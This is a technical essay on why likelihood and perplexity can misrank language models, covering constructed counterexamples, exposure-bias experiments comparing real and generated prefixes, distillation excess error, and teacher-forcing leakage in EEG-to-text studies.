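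A small change makes the model fail on prompted text too. Suppose it copies p, except that at every step it puts 0.46% of its probability on junk tokens that never occur in real text, and it writes only noise after the first junk token. On real text this raises its loss by −ln(1 − 0.0046), or 0.0046 nats per token, the same as before. The chance that a 1,000-token continuation contains no junk is 0.9954^1000, about 1%. This is LeCun's curve with e = 0.46%. Because real text contains no junk tokens, the test score doesn't depend on what the model does after the first one.

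A developer could easily miss a difference of this size. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared learning rates and grouped together all those whose loss came within 0.01 nats of the best. But maximum likelihood training would push against both models. The first loses 4.59 nats on the opening token of every document, an error that a little training would remove. The second gives a much weaker signal at each position, though it always favours less junk. The constructions therefore show that a model can score well and generate badly, but they are weak evidence that training produces such models. They also depend on long sequences, because over a 20-token sentence a loss of 4.61 nats is 0.23 nats per token, which raises perplexity by 26%.

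### A table of stored sentences

A model with good samples and poor likelihood is even easier to construct. It can store a million training sentences and generate by picking one at random. Every sample reads well because a person wrote it. But any test sentence outside the stored set has probability zero, so the NLL is infinite. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* gives an image version that adds imperceptible noise to each stored picture, which keeps the likelihood finite but very poor.

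The table's low likelihood depends on the test sentences being new. If they had leaked into the table, each would have a probability of one in a million, or a negative log-likelihood of 13.8 nats. For a 20-token sentence, that is 0.69 nats per token, a perplexity of 2, which is far better than a model that had not memorized the sentences would achieve.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, point out that human judges would pass such a plagiarist. They also consider a perfect model that has been altered so that it can't produce one test sentence. Its perplexity becomes infinite, but no reader would notice any change in its output.

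They also tested a real system of this kind, which ended a short story by retrieving the best-matching last sentence from the training stories, and compared it with a neural network that generated its own. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that crowdworkers' ratings cannot separate the system's sentences from human ones, retrieval scored 0.47 and the network 0.15. When a classifier could also use the probability that each system gave to a sentence, the scores fell to 0.00 for retrieval and 0.06 for the network, which reverses the order. Both scores are so close to 0 that the reversal means little, and the network was weak by later standards. The human ratings alone show that copied text can score much higher than generated text.

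Likelihood correctly ranks the original noise mixture above the table for continuing prompts, although their unprompted samples suggest the reverse. If a user types a new opening, the table returns nothing because no stored sentence begins that way, whereas the mixture continues the opening as well as p does.

The two constructions can be combined by replacing the noise in the mixture with the table, so that the model copies a stored text 99% of the time and samples from p otherwise. By the same inequality, its NLL is at most 4.61 nats above p's. Two models can therefore have NLLs within 4.61 nats of each other per sequence even though 99% of one's samples are noise and 99% of the other's are human writing.

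### One flipped bit

The bad behaviour in these examples was built in deliberately. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that a large class of transformers must have failures that barely affect perplexity. In their copying task, the model receives a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol and must reproduce the string.

The proof uses a theorem from Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. The theorem covers transformers with compact position embeddings, meaning that the numbers that encode a token's position stay within fixed bounds however long the text is. Rotary embeddings, which most current language models use, meet this condition. For any such model and any tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ, independent of prompt length, such that if two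 prompts have the same length and last token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, the model's next-token probabilities for them differ by at most ε.

Suppose the model copies every prefix of some infinite string α, always giving the correct bit a probability clearly above one half. Let β be the first N bits of α with one bit flipped. If N is larger than 1/δ, the flipped bit is too small a part of the prompt to change the model's choices, so under greedy decoding the model writes the first N bits of α when the user asks for β.

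With 1,000 bits and 99.9% confidence in each, and treating the effect of the flip as zero, the scores are these.

| | Copying α | Copying β |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | correct | wrong |
| Total loss (nats) | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| Log-perplexity (nats per bit) | 0.0010 | 0.0079 |
| Chance of a correct copy when sampling | 37% | 0.04% |

The single wrong bit adds 6.9 nats to the loss, and dividing by 1,000 nearly hides it. At 100,000 bits the two log-perplexities would be 0.00100 and 0.00107. The total loss still separates the two strings, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability of a correct copy. The problem here comes from the averaging, as Veličković and colleagues acknowledge. They note that LongPPL, a variant of perplexity that averages only over tokens that depend on distant context, would probably avoid the effect. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*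 (2025) reports that LongPPL tracks performance on long documents much better than ordinary perplexity does.

In the extreme form of the result, the model copies α with complete certainty and the log-perplexity on β tends to zero. This form also assumes that the software sets a minimum for every probability, so that the wrong bit cannot make the loss infinite.

They score the model by feeding it its own greedy output at each step, rather than the true prefix as in the usual teacher forcing, and measuring the probability it gives to the true next bit. This difference matters little. Under teacher forcing, the prefix after the flipped position would differ from the α case in one more token, and the continuity theorem would still cover every later position except the next one, where the last tokens differ. The floor limits the loss at that position, and averaging makes it negligible too.

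The experiments used a string of N zeros as α and N − 1 zeros followed by a 1 as β. Because the flipped bit comes last, the model's own output and the real bits give the same prefixes as long as the model writes zeros, so scores based on either are the same. Veličković and colleagues tested a small transformer trained only to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and Gemma 3 4B, Google's general language model. In both, the gap between the probabilities for the two strings shrank as N grew. The probability of correctly ending β collapsed, while the log-perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early.

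Long runs of zeros are unusual text, and the theorem does not determine how small δ is for a real model. In a more practical test, Pasten and colleagues gave models 100 Python functions, each in a correct version and a version with a syntax error that differed by one token, and asked whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B Instruct responded to the difference in 21% of the pairs. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family were more sensitive than smaller ones, so the effect may be weaker in today's best systems. The theorem also does not apply if a model writes out intermediate steps whose number grows with the input.

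Averaging also means that training on β hardly corrects the mistake. Veličković and colleagues prove that the gradient from β's averaged loss vanishes as the loss on α goes to zero. They state in the proof that the prediction error goes to zero at every position, which cannot hold at the flipped bit, where the model favours the wrong answer. The conclusion still holds because it needs only the average error to vanish, and the flipped bit's share of the loss falls as 1/N.

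### Accuracy against confidence

Averaging over long texts cannot explain every mismatch, so Veličković and colleagues also study questions with a single yes-or-no answer. They assume that the model is equally confident every time. If it is right with frequency a and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ, its average NLL is

−a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ.

A model that is right 90% of the time at 90% confidence has an average loss (negative log-likelihood) of 0.325 nats. One that is right 95% of the time at 99.9% confidence has a loss of 0.346. Selecting by likelihood would keep the first model, although the second gives more correct answers under sampling (95% against 82%) and under greedy decoding. The second has the higher loss because each of its rare mistakes adds 6.9 nats to its total, against 2.3 for the first.

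Solving for a gives the accuracy that a more confident model needs in order to match the score of 0.325.

| Confidence | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 90.7% |
| 99% | 93.1% |
| 99.9% | 95.3% |
| 99.99% | 96.5% |

A completely confident model must be right every time to avoid an infinite NLL. Likelihood can also favor a more confident model over a more accurate one. A model with 60% confidence and 90% accuracy has an NLL of 0.551, while a model with 80% confidence and 80% accuracy has a better NLL of 0.500, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

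The analysis leaves out a simple remedy for this failure, which is to raise the temperature of the 99.9% model. A temperature of about 2.3 lowers its confidence to 95%, which matches its accuracy, and reduces its NLL to 0.199 without changing its greedy answers. If every model is first rescaled so that its confidence equals its accuracy, then under these assumptions NLL ranks the models exactly by accuracy, provided that they are right more than half the time. Likelihood had penalised the model's miscalibration, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy. Real models are not equally confident about every token, so one temperature would correct them only in part, and it would have to be fitted on data similar to the data they will be used on.

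### Do trained models behave like this?

Some failures of this sort arise in ordinary training. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes one, identified by Bachmann and Nagarajan in 2024, that occurs when the first token of an answer requires planning and the remaining tokens follow easily from it. Teacher forcing supplies the correct first token, so the model learns to predict the later tokens but gets too little signal about the first. For example, if a ten-token answer begins with a choice among five options that determines the rest, a model that guesses the first token at random and knows the rest has a perplexity of only 1.17, yet its answer is wrong 80% of the time. As in the noise mixture, nearly all the loss comes from one early token, but here training does not remove it.

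Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer on parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model's parameters) every 100 steps over 5,000 steps and compared each one's log-perplexity with its F1 score, a measure of accuracy. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, the correlation was −0.94, so likelihood ranked the checkpoints almost perfectly. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, meaning that checkpoints with worse likelihood tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint at that length had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident. They chose parity because transformers are known to generalise badly to longer strings on this task. The result is therefore evidence that distribution shift can reverse the ranking in a hard case, but it doesn't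 show how often this happens with ordinary text.

Shift can also matter in large pretraining projects. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compared how models ranked by loss with how they ranked by average benchmark score. Agreement was 42% when loss was measured on held-out training documents, 87% on selected web documents and 93% on benchmark data. A code set reached 94%, but the developers had chosen it because it agreed with programming benchmarks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that runs of every size and training strategy fell on a single curve of validation loss against benchmark performance. Half of that comparison used the likelihood of the correct answer as the benchmark result, and much of the rest was multiple choice, so it is weak evidence about free-running text.

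Likelihood and output quality disagree most sharply in fine-tuning. *LIMA* (2023) reported that perplexity on held-out questions rose during training while the quality of the answers, as graded by ChatGPT, improved. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model on about 4,000 examples. The loss was lowest, at 1.18, after the second pass through the data, when the model won 16.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to instructions. After the eleventh pass, the loss was 2.19 and the model won 29.77%. Growing overconfidence would produce this pattern, but neither project tested whether changing the temperature would make the loss rank the checkpoints in the same order as answer quality.

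O'Neill and colleagues found no such reversal in fine-tuning experiments on four companies' datasets. The loss began to rise after about two passes through the data, and judged quality did not improve after that point. For a given model, dataset and training recipe, lower loss went with higher quality, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. This relation did not hold across model families.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how choosing checkpoints by likelihood affects accuracy. In 75 fine-tuning runs on mathematics and commonsense questions, the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. The checkpoint with the lowest NLL was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last one (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32). Choosing the checkpoint whose generated answers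 were most accurate on the validation questions gave higher accuracy than choosing by NLL, by 0.71 points in 60 mathematics runs and 1.05 points in 12 new commonsense runs, but it did no better than keeping the last checkpoint. When they repeated the selection on 12 existing mathematics runs with more validation questions, the NLL choice was only 0.10 points less accurate than the last checkpoint, well within the margin of error.

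## Experiments that swap real prefixes for generated ones

Keeping the model fixed and changing only what it reads isolates exposure bias better than comparing checkpoints, which also differ in other ways. In this test, the model continues a passage that a person wrote and a passage that it wrote itself, and the experimenter compares the two continuations. If exposure bias does serious harm, the continuation of the human passage should be clearly better, and the gap should widen as the passages get longer. Two groups ran versions of this test on small language models. One found a loss of 1% or 2% that did not grow with length. The other found a loss of 39% under ordinary sampling, and the loss grew with length.

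### Continuing real and generated text

By 2019 researchers had published more than a dozen remedies for exposure bias, but hardly anyone had measured how serious it was. He, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure it in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019; the numbers here are from the final version, published in 2021). They trained a 16-layer transformer by maximum likelihood on half of WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia, and kept the other half for comparison. The model's test perplexity was 27.8.

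The researchers first read samples in which the model continued real text, its own text, real text with the words shuffled, and words drawn at random from the vocabulary. One prompt came from the article on Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam. After 100 real tokens, the model wrote that he was captain of a squadron recently withdrawn from France. After 100 tokens of its own, it wrote that he was appointed chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and flew jets and Japanese Zero fighters. Both continuations were fluent. The model still wrote nearly normal sentences after the shuffled text, and even after the random words its output had basic sentence structure.

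Since small differences are hard to judge by eye, He and colleagues defined two ratios. For the first, EB-M, they take a 20-token prompt from real text, extend it by l tokens that are either real or generated, and let the model write 20 more. Then

EB-M(l) = score of the continuations after data prefixes / score of the continuations after model prefixes.

The score can be any measure of quality or variety, such as BLEU, computed on 10,000 continuations against 10,000 real passages. The second ratio, EB-C, concerns only the next token:

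EB-C(l) = average error after model prefixes / average error after data prefixes,

where the error is the distance between the model's next-token distribution and the true one. Both ratios exceed 1 if the model does worse on its own text.

EB-C requires the true distribution, which nobody has for English, so He et al. made an artificial language. They used a 16-layer network trained on all of WikiText-103 as the true distribution and sampled a training set from it about as large as the original. They then trained a 4-layer network on the sample. The smaller network learned the language imperfectly, with a perplexity of 84 on real test text, compared with 24 for the 16-layer network.

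| Measure | 20-token prefix | 60 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| EB-M, backward BLEU | 1.002 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| EB-C, total variation distance | 1.005 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon divergence | 1.019 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| EB-M, BLEU, shuffled prefix | 1.059 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon, shuffled prefix | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

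Backward BLEU scores real text using generated text as the reference, so it falls when the generated text lacks variety. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint, and it can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. In the last two rows, shuffled real text replaces the model's own text.

EB-M stayed between 0.998 and 1.010 across five scores and six prefix lengths. The ratios were similar for an older recurrent network, for longer and shorter continuations, and for top-k sampling with k = 40. Only the ratio for backward BLEU rose with prefix length. The rise is small but several times the variation between repeated runs, so the model may lose a little variety as it generates more text.

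The EB-M results are weaker evidence than they look. Shuffling all the words of a prefix lowered the BLEU of the continuation by only 6% to 10%, so a slightly odd prefix would not lower it much either. BLEU here counts short runs of words that also occur somewhere in 10,000 real passages, and almost any ordinary sentence has many of those.

EB-C is more sensitive. At 100 tokens, shuffled prefixes nearly doubled the error, while the model's own prefixes raised it by about 1%. We would see that increase if one in a hundred of the model's own prefixes were as damaging as shuffled text and the rest were harmless. If a model instead derailed permanently with probability 1% per token, as in LeCun's formula, 63% of its prefixes would be derailed after 100 tokens. If each of those were as damaging as shuffled text, EB-C would be about 1.6. The measured value of 1.009 rules out anything close to that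 for this student, even though it was a poor model.

An EB-C of 1 doesn't rule out an accumulation of false statements. EB-C takes the prefix as given and measures how well the model predicts what comes next. Once the text has put Headlam in Moth City, a good continuation keeps Headlam there. LeCun's tree of correct answers is about the whole text, so a model can leave the tree at a steady rate and still have an EB-C of 1.

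He et al. also paid crowdworkers to rate continuations from 0 to 5. The raters scored quality before seeing the prefix, so that its errors would not affect their judgement, and then scored how well the continuation fitted the prefix. Each condition had 250 continuations with five ratings each.

| Prefix length | Quality, data prefix | Quality, model prefix | Consistency, data prefix | Consistency, model prefix |
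|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

The gap in quality is about 1% and the gap in consistency about 3%, and neither grows. The consistency gap may come partly from the generated prefixes themselves, since it is harder to continue a passage consistently when it makes less sense. The ratings are also noisy. Quality after real prefixes varied by 0.37 between prefix lengths, roughly ten times the gap being measured, and the gap itself varied by 0.08 between runs. These figures are compatible with a true quality loss of 3%, but not with a collapse in quality.

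### Self-recovery

The samples from shuffled passages suggested that the model can get back to reasonable text after a bad prefix, which He and colleagues call self-recovery. To test this, they gave the model prefixes that were either shuffled or had 30% of their tokens replaced with random ones, let it write freely for a stretch, and scored only the next 20 tokens. In every case, the damage to those 20 tokens decreased as the free stretch got longer, whereas compounding errors would have made it increase.

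A small German-to-English translation trial gave similar results. When the experimenters forced the output to begin with three random tokens, the system usually went on to translate much of the sentence. For example, one output for a sentence about going to court begins "ge bor last" and continues "year , i went to court".

They hypothesise that the model's own prefixes distort its predictions somewhat, but that self-recovery stops the distortion from building up. LeCun's formula leaves out this kind of repair, while Miranda's two-state model allows it. The evidence for recovery is good, but it comes from artificial damage, which is easy to recognise as noise. A fluent false sentence, or one that repeats the sentence before it, gives the model no such signal. Recovery from shuffled words is therefore weak evidence that a model recovers from its own mistakes. The EB-C results are more direct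 evidence on this question.

He and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could pass their test perfectly and still write nonsense. If it picked each word independently, the prefix would not affect its predictions. The ratios therefore measure only the effect of switching from real to generated prefixes, and a low value does not indicate good text. The researchers made the same point with ScratchGAN, an adversarially trained model. Most of its EB-C values were below 1, meaning it predicted better from its own prefixes than from real ones, but its developers acknowledged that its output was worse than an ordinary maximum-likelihood model's.

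They also warn against running the test with a single reference answer. Suppose the question is "what did you do yesterday?", the reference is "I watched a movie", and the model generates "I went to school". Giving the model the prefix "I watched" will raise its BLEU score by steering it toward the reference, which is only one of many good answers. This gain has nothing to do with exposure bias. A fair comparison would need a human completion of "I went", which requires collecting new data.

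Finally, He and colleagues ask what sort of model would have a high EB-C. In their example, the real data are two-letter strings of A and B, all four equally likely. The model writes A first with probability 0.9. After A it writes A again with probability 0.9, and after B it correctly gives both letters equal probability. Its total variation error is 0.4 after A and 0 after B. The average error is 0.2 over real first letters and 0.36 over the model's own, and EB-C is the ratio of the two, 1.8. They argue that maximum likelihood training is unlikely to produce such a model. If the model predicts better after B, it was probably trained on more strings that begin with B, so it should also write B first more often.

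The argument works for two common letters but is less convincing for long prefixes in a real language. A model trained on finite data has to leave some probability for prefixes it has never seen. If it gives a strange prefix a thousand times the probability that people do, it overproduces that prefix and also predicts badly what follows, because it has seen almost no examples of it in training. How much this matters depends on how often such prefixes come up, which has to be measured.

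### Regret against an oracle

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a similar comparison. To measure both of their sums, the teacher-forced loss and the generation loss, they needed a stand-in for the true next-token distribution. They used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that they had fine-tuned on WikiText-103, and called it the oracle. They tested the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, without fine-tuning. It received 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from WikiText-103 and extended each one to a total length of up to 512 tokens.

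Let ε be the teacher-forced loss per token and R(l) the generation loss over the first l tokens, both measured as the KL divergence between the oracle's predictions and the model's. Arora and colleagues call R the regret, a term from imitation learning for how much worse a learner does than the expert. If the switch of prefixes did no harm, R(l) would be l × ε. The excess error is the percentage by which it is higher:

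excess error = (R(l) − lε) / (lε) × 100.

For example, if ε is 0.5 nats, 512 tokens should cost 256 nats. With an excess error of 39% they cost about 356.

They repeated the measurement with several decoding rules. The decoding rule affects only which prefixes the model generates. They still measured the error at each step between the model's untrimmed distribution and the oracle's, so ε is the same in every row.

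| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repeated four-token runs | Distinct tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 61% | 90% | 7,833 |
| Beam search, 5 sequences | 70% | 81% | 10,966 |
| Ancestral sampling | 39% | 19% | 23,729 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% | 25,225 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 17% | 26,251 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 49% | 22% | 22,582 |
| Human text | – | 3% | 28,739 |

Decoding rules with less excess error also repeat less, with only greedy choice and beam search out of order. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that accumulated error causes poor text. In *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, Chiang and Chen examine GPT-2's hidden states and the mistakes it makes before its text degenerates, and conclude more cautiously that exposure bias is probably a partial cause.

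The table is weaker evidence for a causal link than Arora and colleagues suggest. A perfect model would have no error after any prefix, and so no regret under any decoding rule. But with greedy decoding it would still give one fixed continuation for each prompt, with none of the variety of human writing. Decoding rules can therefore change the quality of text without any exposure bias. The excess error at temperature 1.2 may also be low because the model and the oracle both give nearly flat distributions after a rather random prefix, and two flat distributions are close to each other.

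Arora and colleagues also plot the regret divided by ε against length and report that it grows almost quadratically, as the worst-case bound from imitation learning allows. That may be right, but the total error is still small. If the 61% for greedy choice applies to complete texts of 512 tokens, the total is about 820 times ε, which is much closer to the 512 times ε expected without accumulation than to the worst case of 512², or about 262,000, times ε.

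Their case against perplexity relies on two correlations. Log perplexity correlates at 0.9997 with the error per token on data prefixes, but at only 0.40 with the regret per token. The first correlation is close to 1 almost by definition, because the two quantities differ only by the entropy of the text. The second is computed over different text lengths for one model, so it shows only that perplexity up to token l doesn't track regret up to token l. It doesn't show whether models with better perplexity have lower regret, which is what someone choosing between models would want to know.

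### Why the two results differ

For ancestral sampling, EB-C and the excess error are nearly the same quantity, since both compare the average next-token error on the model's own prefixes with the error on real ones. He and colleagues found a ratio of at most 1.03, and Arora and colleagues found 1.39. Arora and colleagues object that earlier tests, including He and colleagues', rest on an informal definition of exposure bias, but the formula for EB-C is as exact as theirs. The set-ups differ in at least four ways that could matter more than the definitions.

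Arora and colleagues tested up to 512 tokens, while He and colleagues stopped at 100-token prefixes. Arora and colleagues report that excess error over real text grows roughly linearly with length, so an excess of 39% over 512 tokens implies about 8% over the first 100 tokens, and about 15% at the hundredth token itself. Length alone therefore explains much but not all of the gap.

The distance measures also respond differently to very wrong predictions, because KL divergence has no upper limit, while total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence do. Suppose that 2% of the model's own prefixes lead to a completely wrong prediction and the rest do no harm. With invented but plausible values, the average KL might be 0.5 nats for the harmless prefixes and 10 nats for the harmful ones, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence 0.10 and 0.60. The KL ratio is then 1.38 and the Jensen–Shannon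 ratio 1.10. If the 15% at the hundredth token shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 4%, not far above what He and colleagues measured. By this rough arithmetic, the two sets of numbers conflict much less than the conclusions drawn from them. It also suggests that the harm is concentrated in a few texts that go badly wrong, which a bounded measure understates and KL exaggerates.

The oracles also differ in reliability. In the artificial language, the large network is the true distribution by construction, and the student was trained on its samples. In the GPT-2 experiment, the oracle is an approximation trained on real text. It was not trained on the odd prefixes that the small model writes, so its predictions there may be as unreliable as the small model's. This could bias the result in either direction. If the oracle predicts poorly after a strange prefix, the disagreement counts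 as the small model's error. If the small model has repeated one sentence nine times, the oracle, also a GPT-2, may assign high probability to a tenth repetition, and the worst text then counts as nearly free of error.

The GPT-2 test compares a small model that OpenAI trained on web pages with an oracle that had further training on Wikipedia. The data prefixes are Wikipedia text, but when the small model writes freely, it may drift towards the style of the web. This change of subject and style could cause some of the excess error. The test therefore measures how far the small model moves away from a Wikipedia-trained one, and exposure bias accounts for only part of that difference.

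The fourth difference is in what counts as zero excess error. The regret can fall below l × ε, which Arora and colleagues describe as a lower bound reached when errors do not accumulate. Suppose the model in the two-letter language now writes B first, rather than A, with probability 0.9. Its error on the second letter is still 0.2 over real first letters but only 0.04 over its own, because it mostly writes the letter that it can continue. The excess error on that letter is therefore −80%. A model that does better on its own prefixes than on real ones isn't necessarily good, since a model that keeps to easy sentences would also do so. The upper bound isn't guaranteed either, because its proof requires a penalty of at most 1 per step, which KL can exceed.

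Neither study settles the matter for current systems, because the models had perplexities of 24 to 84 on Wikipedia text and the longest text in either test was 512 tokens. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes to recover from, but people use it for much longer texts.

### Exposure bias as a failure to generalise

Both experiments rely on the assumption that real prefixes are familiar to the model and generated ones are not. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, questions this assumption. A passage of 100 real words from a test set is almost certainly new to the model too, so every prediction beyond the first few tokens requires the model to generalise to an unseen prefix, real or generated. The important question is whether generated prefixes are harder to generalise to than real ones.

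Schmidt points out that conditioning on real prefixes follows from maximum likelihood and from writing the probability of a sequence as a product, and that a flexible enough model trained this way can match the training distribution. He concludes that exposure bias is a failure to generalise by some measure other than likelihood, usually an unstated one. He illustrates this with four generated sentences. One resembles the test set, two are plausible but happen not to be in it, and one is malformed. Any probability the model assigns to the last three lowers its test score equally, so the score doesn't distinguish the malformed sentence from the two plausible ones.

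On this view, the remedies for exposure bias are forms of regularisation, meaning changes to training that keep a model from fitting its data too closely. Schmidt notes that all the remedies he reviewed were reported to improve test likelihood, as regularisation would. His own method, which uses reinforcement learning but stays close to maximum likelihood, improved it too. The view also fits the control experiment at Google in which random words gave part of the gain from scheduled sampling. He et al. rejected an earlier measurement by Xu et al. (2019), which compared a model's performance on training and test text, because it measured the generalisation gap instead of exposure bias. If Schmidt is right, the two are harder to separate than He et al. assumed, including in the swap tests.

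The swap tests are still worth running despite Schmidt's argument, because a model might generalise well to new human text and badly to its own, and only a comparison of the two kinds of prefix can detect that. The argument is hard to refute, since the "other measure" can be almost anything, but it is useful because it obliges anyone who reports exposure bias to name the measure by which the output is worse.

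### Excess error between teacher and student models

As of 2026, the excess-error measure is used in distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. The teacher takes the place of the oracle. This removes the need to assume that the teacher is the true distribution of language, because the student's task is to match the teacher.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, applied it to models that answer questions about images. The teachers had 7 to 8 billion parameters and the students up to 1.7 billion. They tested on 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens. For students trained by ordinary fine-tuning or standard distillation, excess error rose quickly and then levelled off at around 30%. At a constant percentage, total error grows in proportion to length, but faster than on the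 teacher's own prefixes. This supports Arora and colleagues' finding that the penalty is real, but contradicts their finding that it keeps growing. The plateau would also be expected if a model goes off track and recovers at steady rates.

To reduce exposure bias, Chen and colleagues add one step of the student's own generation to training. At each position in the real answer, the student proposes four candidate next tokens and is trained to match the teacher's prediction after each one. With this training, excess error stayed between −10% and 10%. It was negative early in the text, meaning the student was closer to the teacher on its own prefixes than on the teacher's. Chen and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that some exposure bias remains, because the student still behaves differently on the two kinds of prefix.

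This change alone raised the average score over six benchmarks from 64.3 to 66.4. But several of those benchmarks require only a short answer or a multiple-choice letter, which leaves little room for errors to accumulate, so the gain may have come from the extra supervision rather than from reducing accumulated errors. In the same project, a different method that trains the student on its own complete answers scored 2.3 points below standard distillation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the student's answers were too often wrong to learn from.

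Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, applied the measure to students of GPT-2. They trained each student on fixed text to match the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final predictions, and found less excess error than with standard distillation. For the smallest student, adding their method to distillation by reverse KL also raised average overlap with reference answers from 17.6 to 21.1. The students never saw their own output in training, so the mismatch in prefixes was as large as before but caused less error. This gives some support to Schmidt's view, since better imitation on fixed text carried over to generated text.

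Dhakal and colleagues attribute the excess solely to the student's own prefixes, which is justified only if the teacher's predictions after those prefixes are worth imitating. The measure also needs an oracle better than the model under test, and none exists for the strongest model available. Human ratings of continuations, like those He and colleagues collected, do not need an oracle, but to evaluate a strong model, raters would have to judge passages far longer than 20 tokens and check whether they are true.

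## Systems scored both with and without the correct prefix

Several research groups have each scored a trained system twice on the same test, once with teacher forcing and once free-running, by comparing its outputs with a reference answer. The free-running score is usually lower, in one field by a factor of nearly three. Such a gap can appear even in a model whose errors do not compound, so it is not enough to show exposure bias.

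Suppose the question is "Where does Mike work?", the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and the model's own answer is "Stanford University". Under teacher forcing, the model misses "Massachusetts", but the scorer then supplies that word and the model easily predicts "Institute", "of" and "Technology". It gets three of the four words right, or 75%. When it generates freely, it writes "Stanford University" and gets none right. The model makes the same mistake both times, and the gap between the scores is due to leakage, because the correct prefix contains part of the answer.

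The harm people usually mean by exposure bias is error feedback, in which one mistake makes others more likely. Scores can be low under a strict metric even without leakage or error feedback. If only a fully correct answer counts, LeCun's (1 − e)^n formula implies that most long answers fail even when the error rate per token is low.

With greedy decoding, a model gets the same exact-match score whether it is given the correct prefix or its own output. Until its first error, its output is identical to the correct prefix, so it reproduces the full reference if and only if it would pick every token correctly under teacher forcing. Any gap between teacher-forced token accuracy and free-running exact-match accuracy therefore comes entirely from scoring individual tokens in one case and whole answers in the other.

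### Reading sentences from brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Since 2022, several groups have trained models to predict the sentence a person is reading from their EEG. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, pointed out that these groups had often scored their models with teacher forcing. They retrained a well-known system that passes EEG features to BART, a pretrained text generator, and tried a second generator, T5. They also trained and tested both on random numbers in place of EEG.

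| Model | Input | BLEU-1, teacher-forced | BLEU-1, free-running | Word error rate, teacher-forced | Word error rate, free-running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 | 78% | 108% |
| BART | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 | 78% | 111% |
| T5 | EEG | 43.5 | 16.6 | 81% | 111% |
| T5 | Noise | 43.6 | 15.5 | 81% | 112% |

BLEU-1 is BLEU for single words. The word error rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

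Noise scores as well as EEG in both regimes, apart from about one point for free-running T5. The teacher-forced score of 39 therefore comes from BART's ability to guess the next word of an English sentence from the correct words before it, not from the brain signal. For a test sentence from a review that called a film not particularly good, the teacher-forced output began "'s a a bad good movie, but it is it", which is a list of guesses, one after each real word. The model trained on noise produced the identical list. At the word "Tinseltown" in the review, both models missed the beginning and then correctly gave "seltown", because the scorer had supplied "Tin".

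Without the real preceding words, the EEG model's output for the first review was "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The noise model wrote about someone educated at the University of Virginia. The training sentences include Wikipedia text, which probably explains the biographies. Jo and colleagues used beam search with a strong repetition penalty for the free-running scores, so the decoding rule may account for some of the gap. That doesn't make the EEG result any stronger, since the noise model did equally well under the same rule.

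Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise test on eight models. For the six they scored both ways, BLEU-1 on EEG was between 38 and 43 with teacher forcing and between 8 and 17 without it. Scores on noise were within about a point of the EEG scores in every case. Zhang and colleagues note that the developers of DeWave, one of these systems, openly said they used teacher forcing to eliminate accumulated error.

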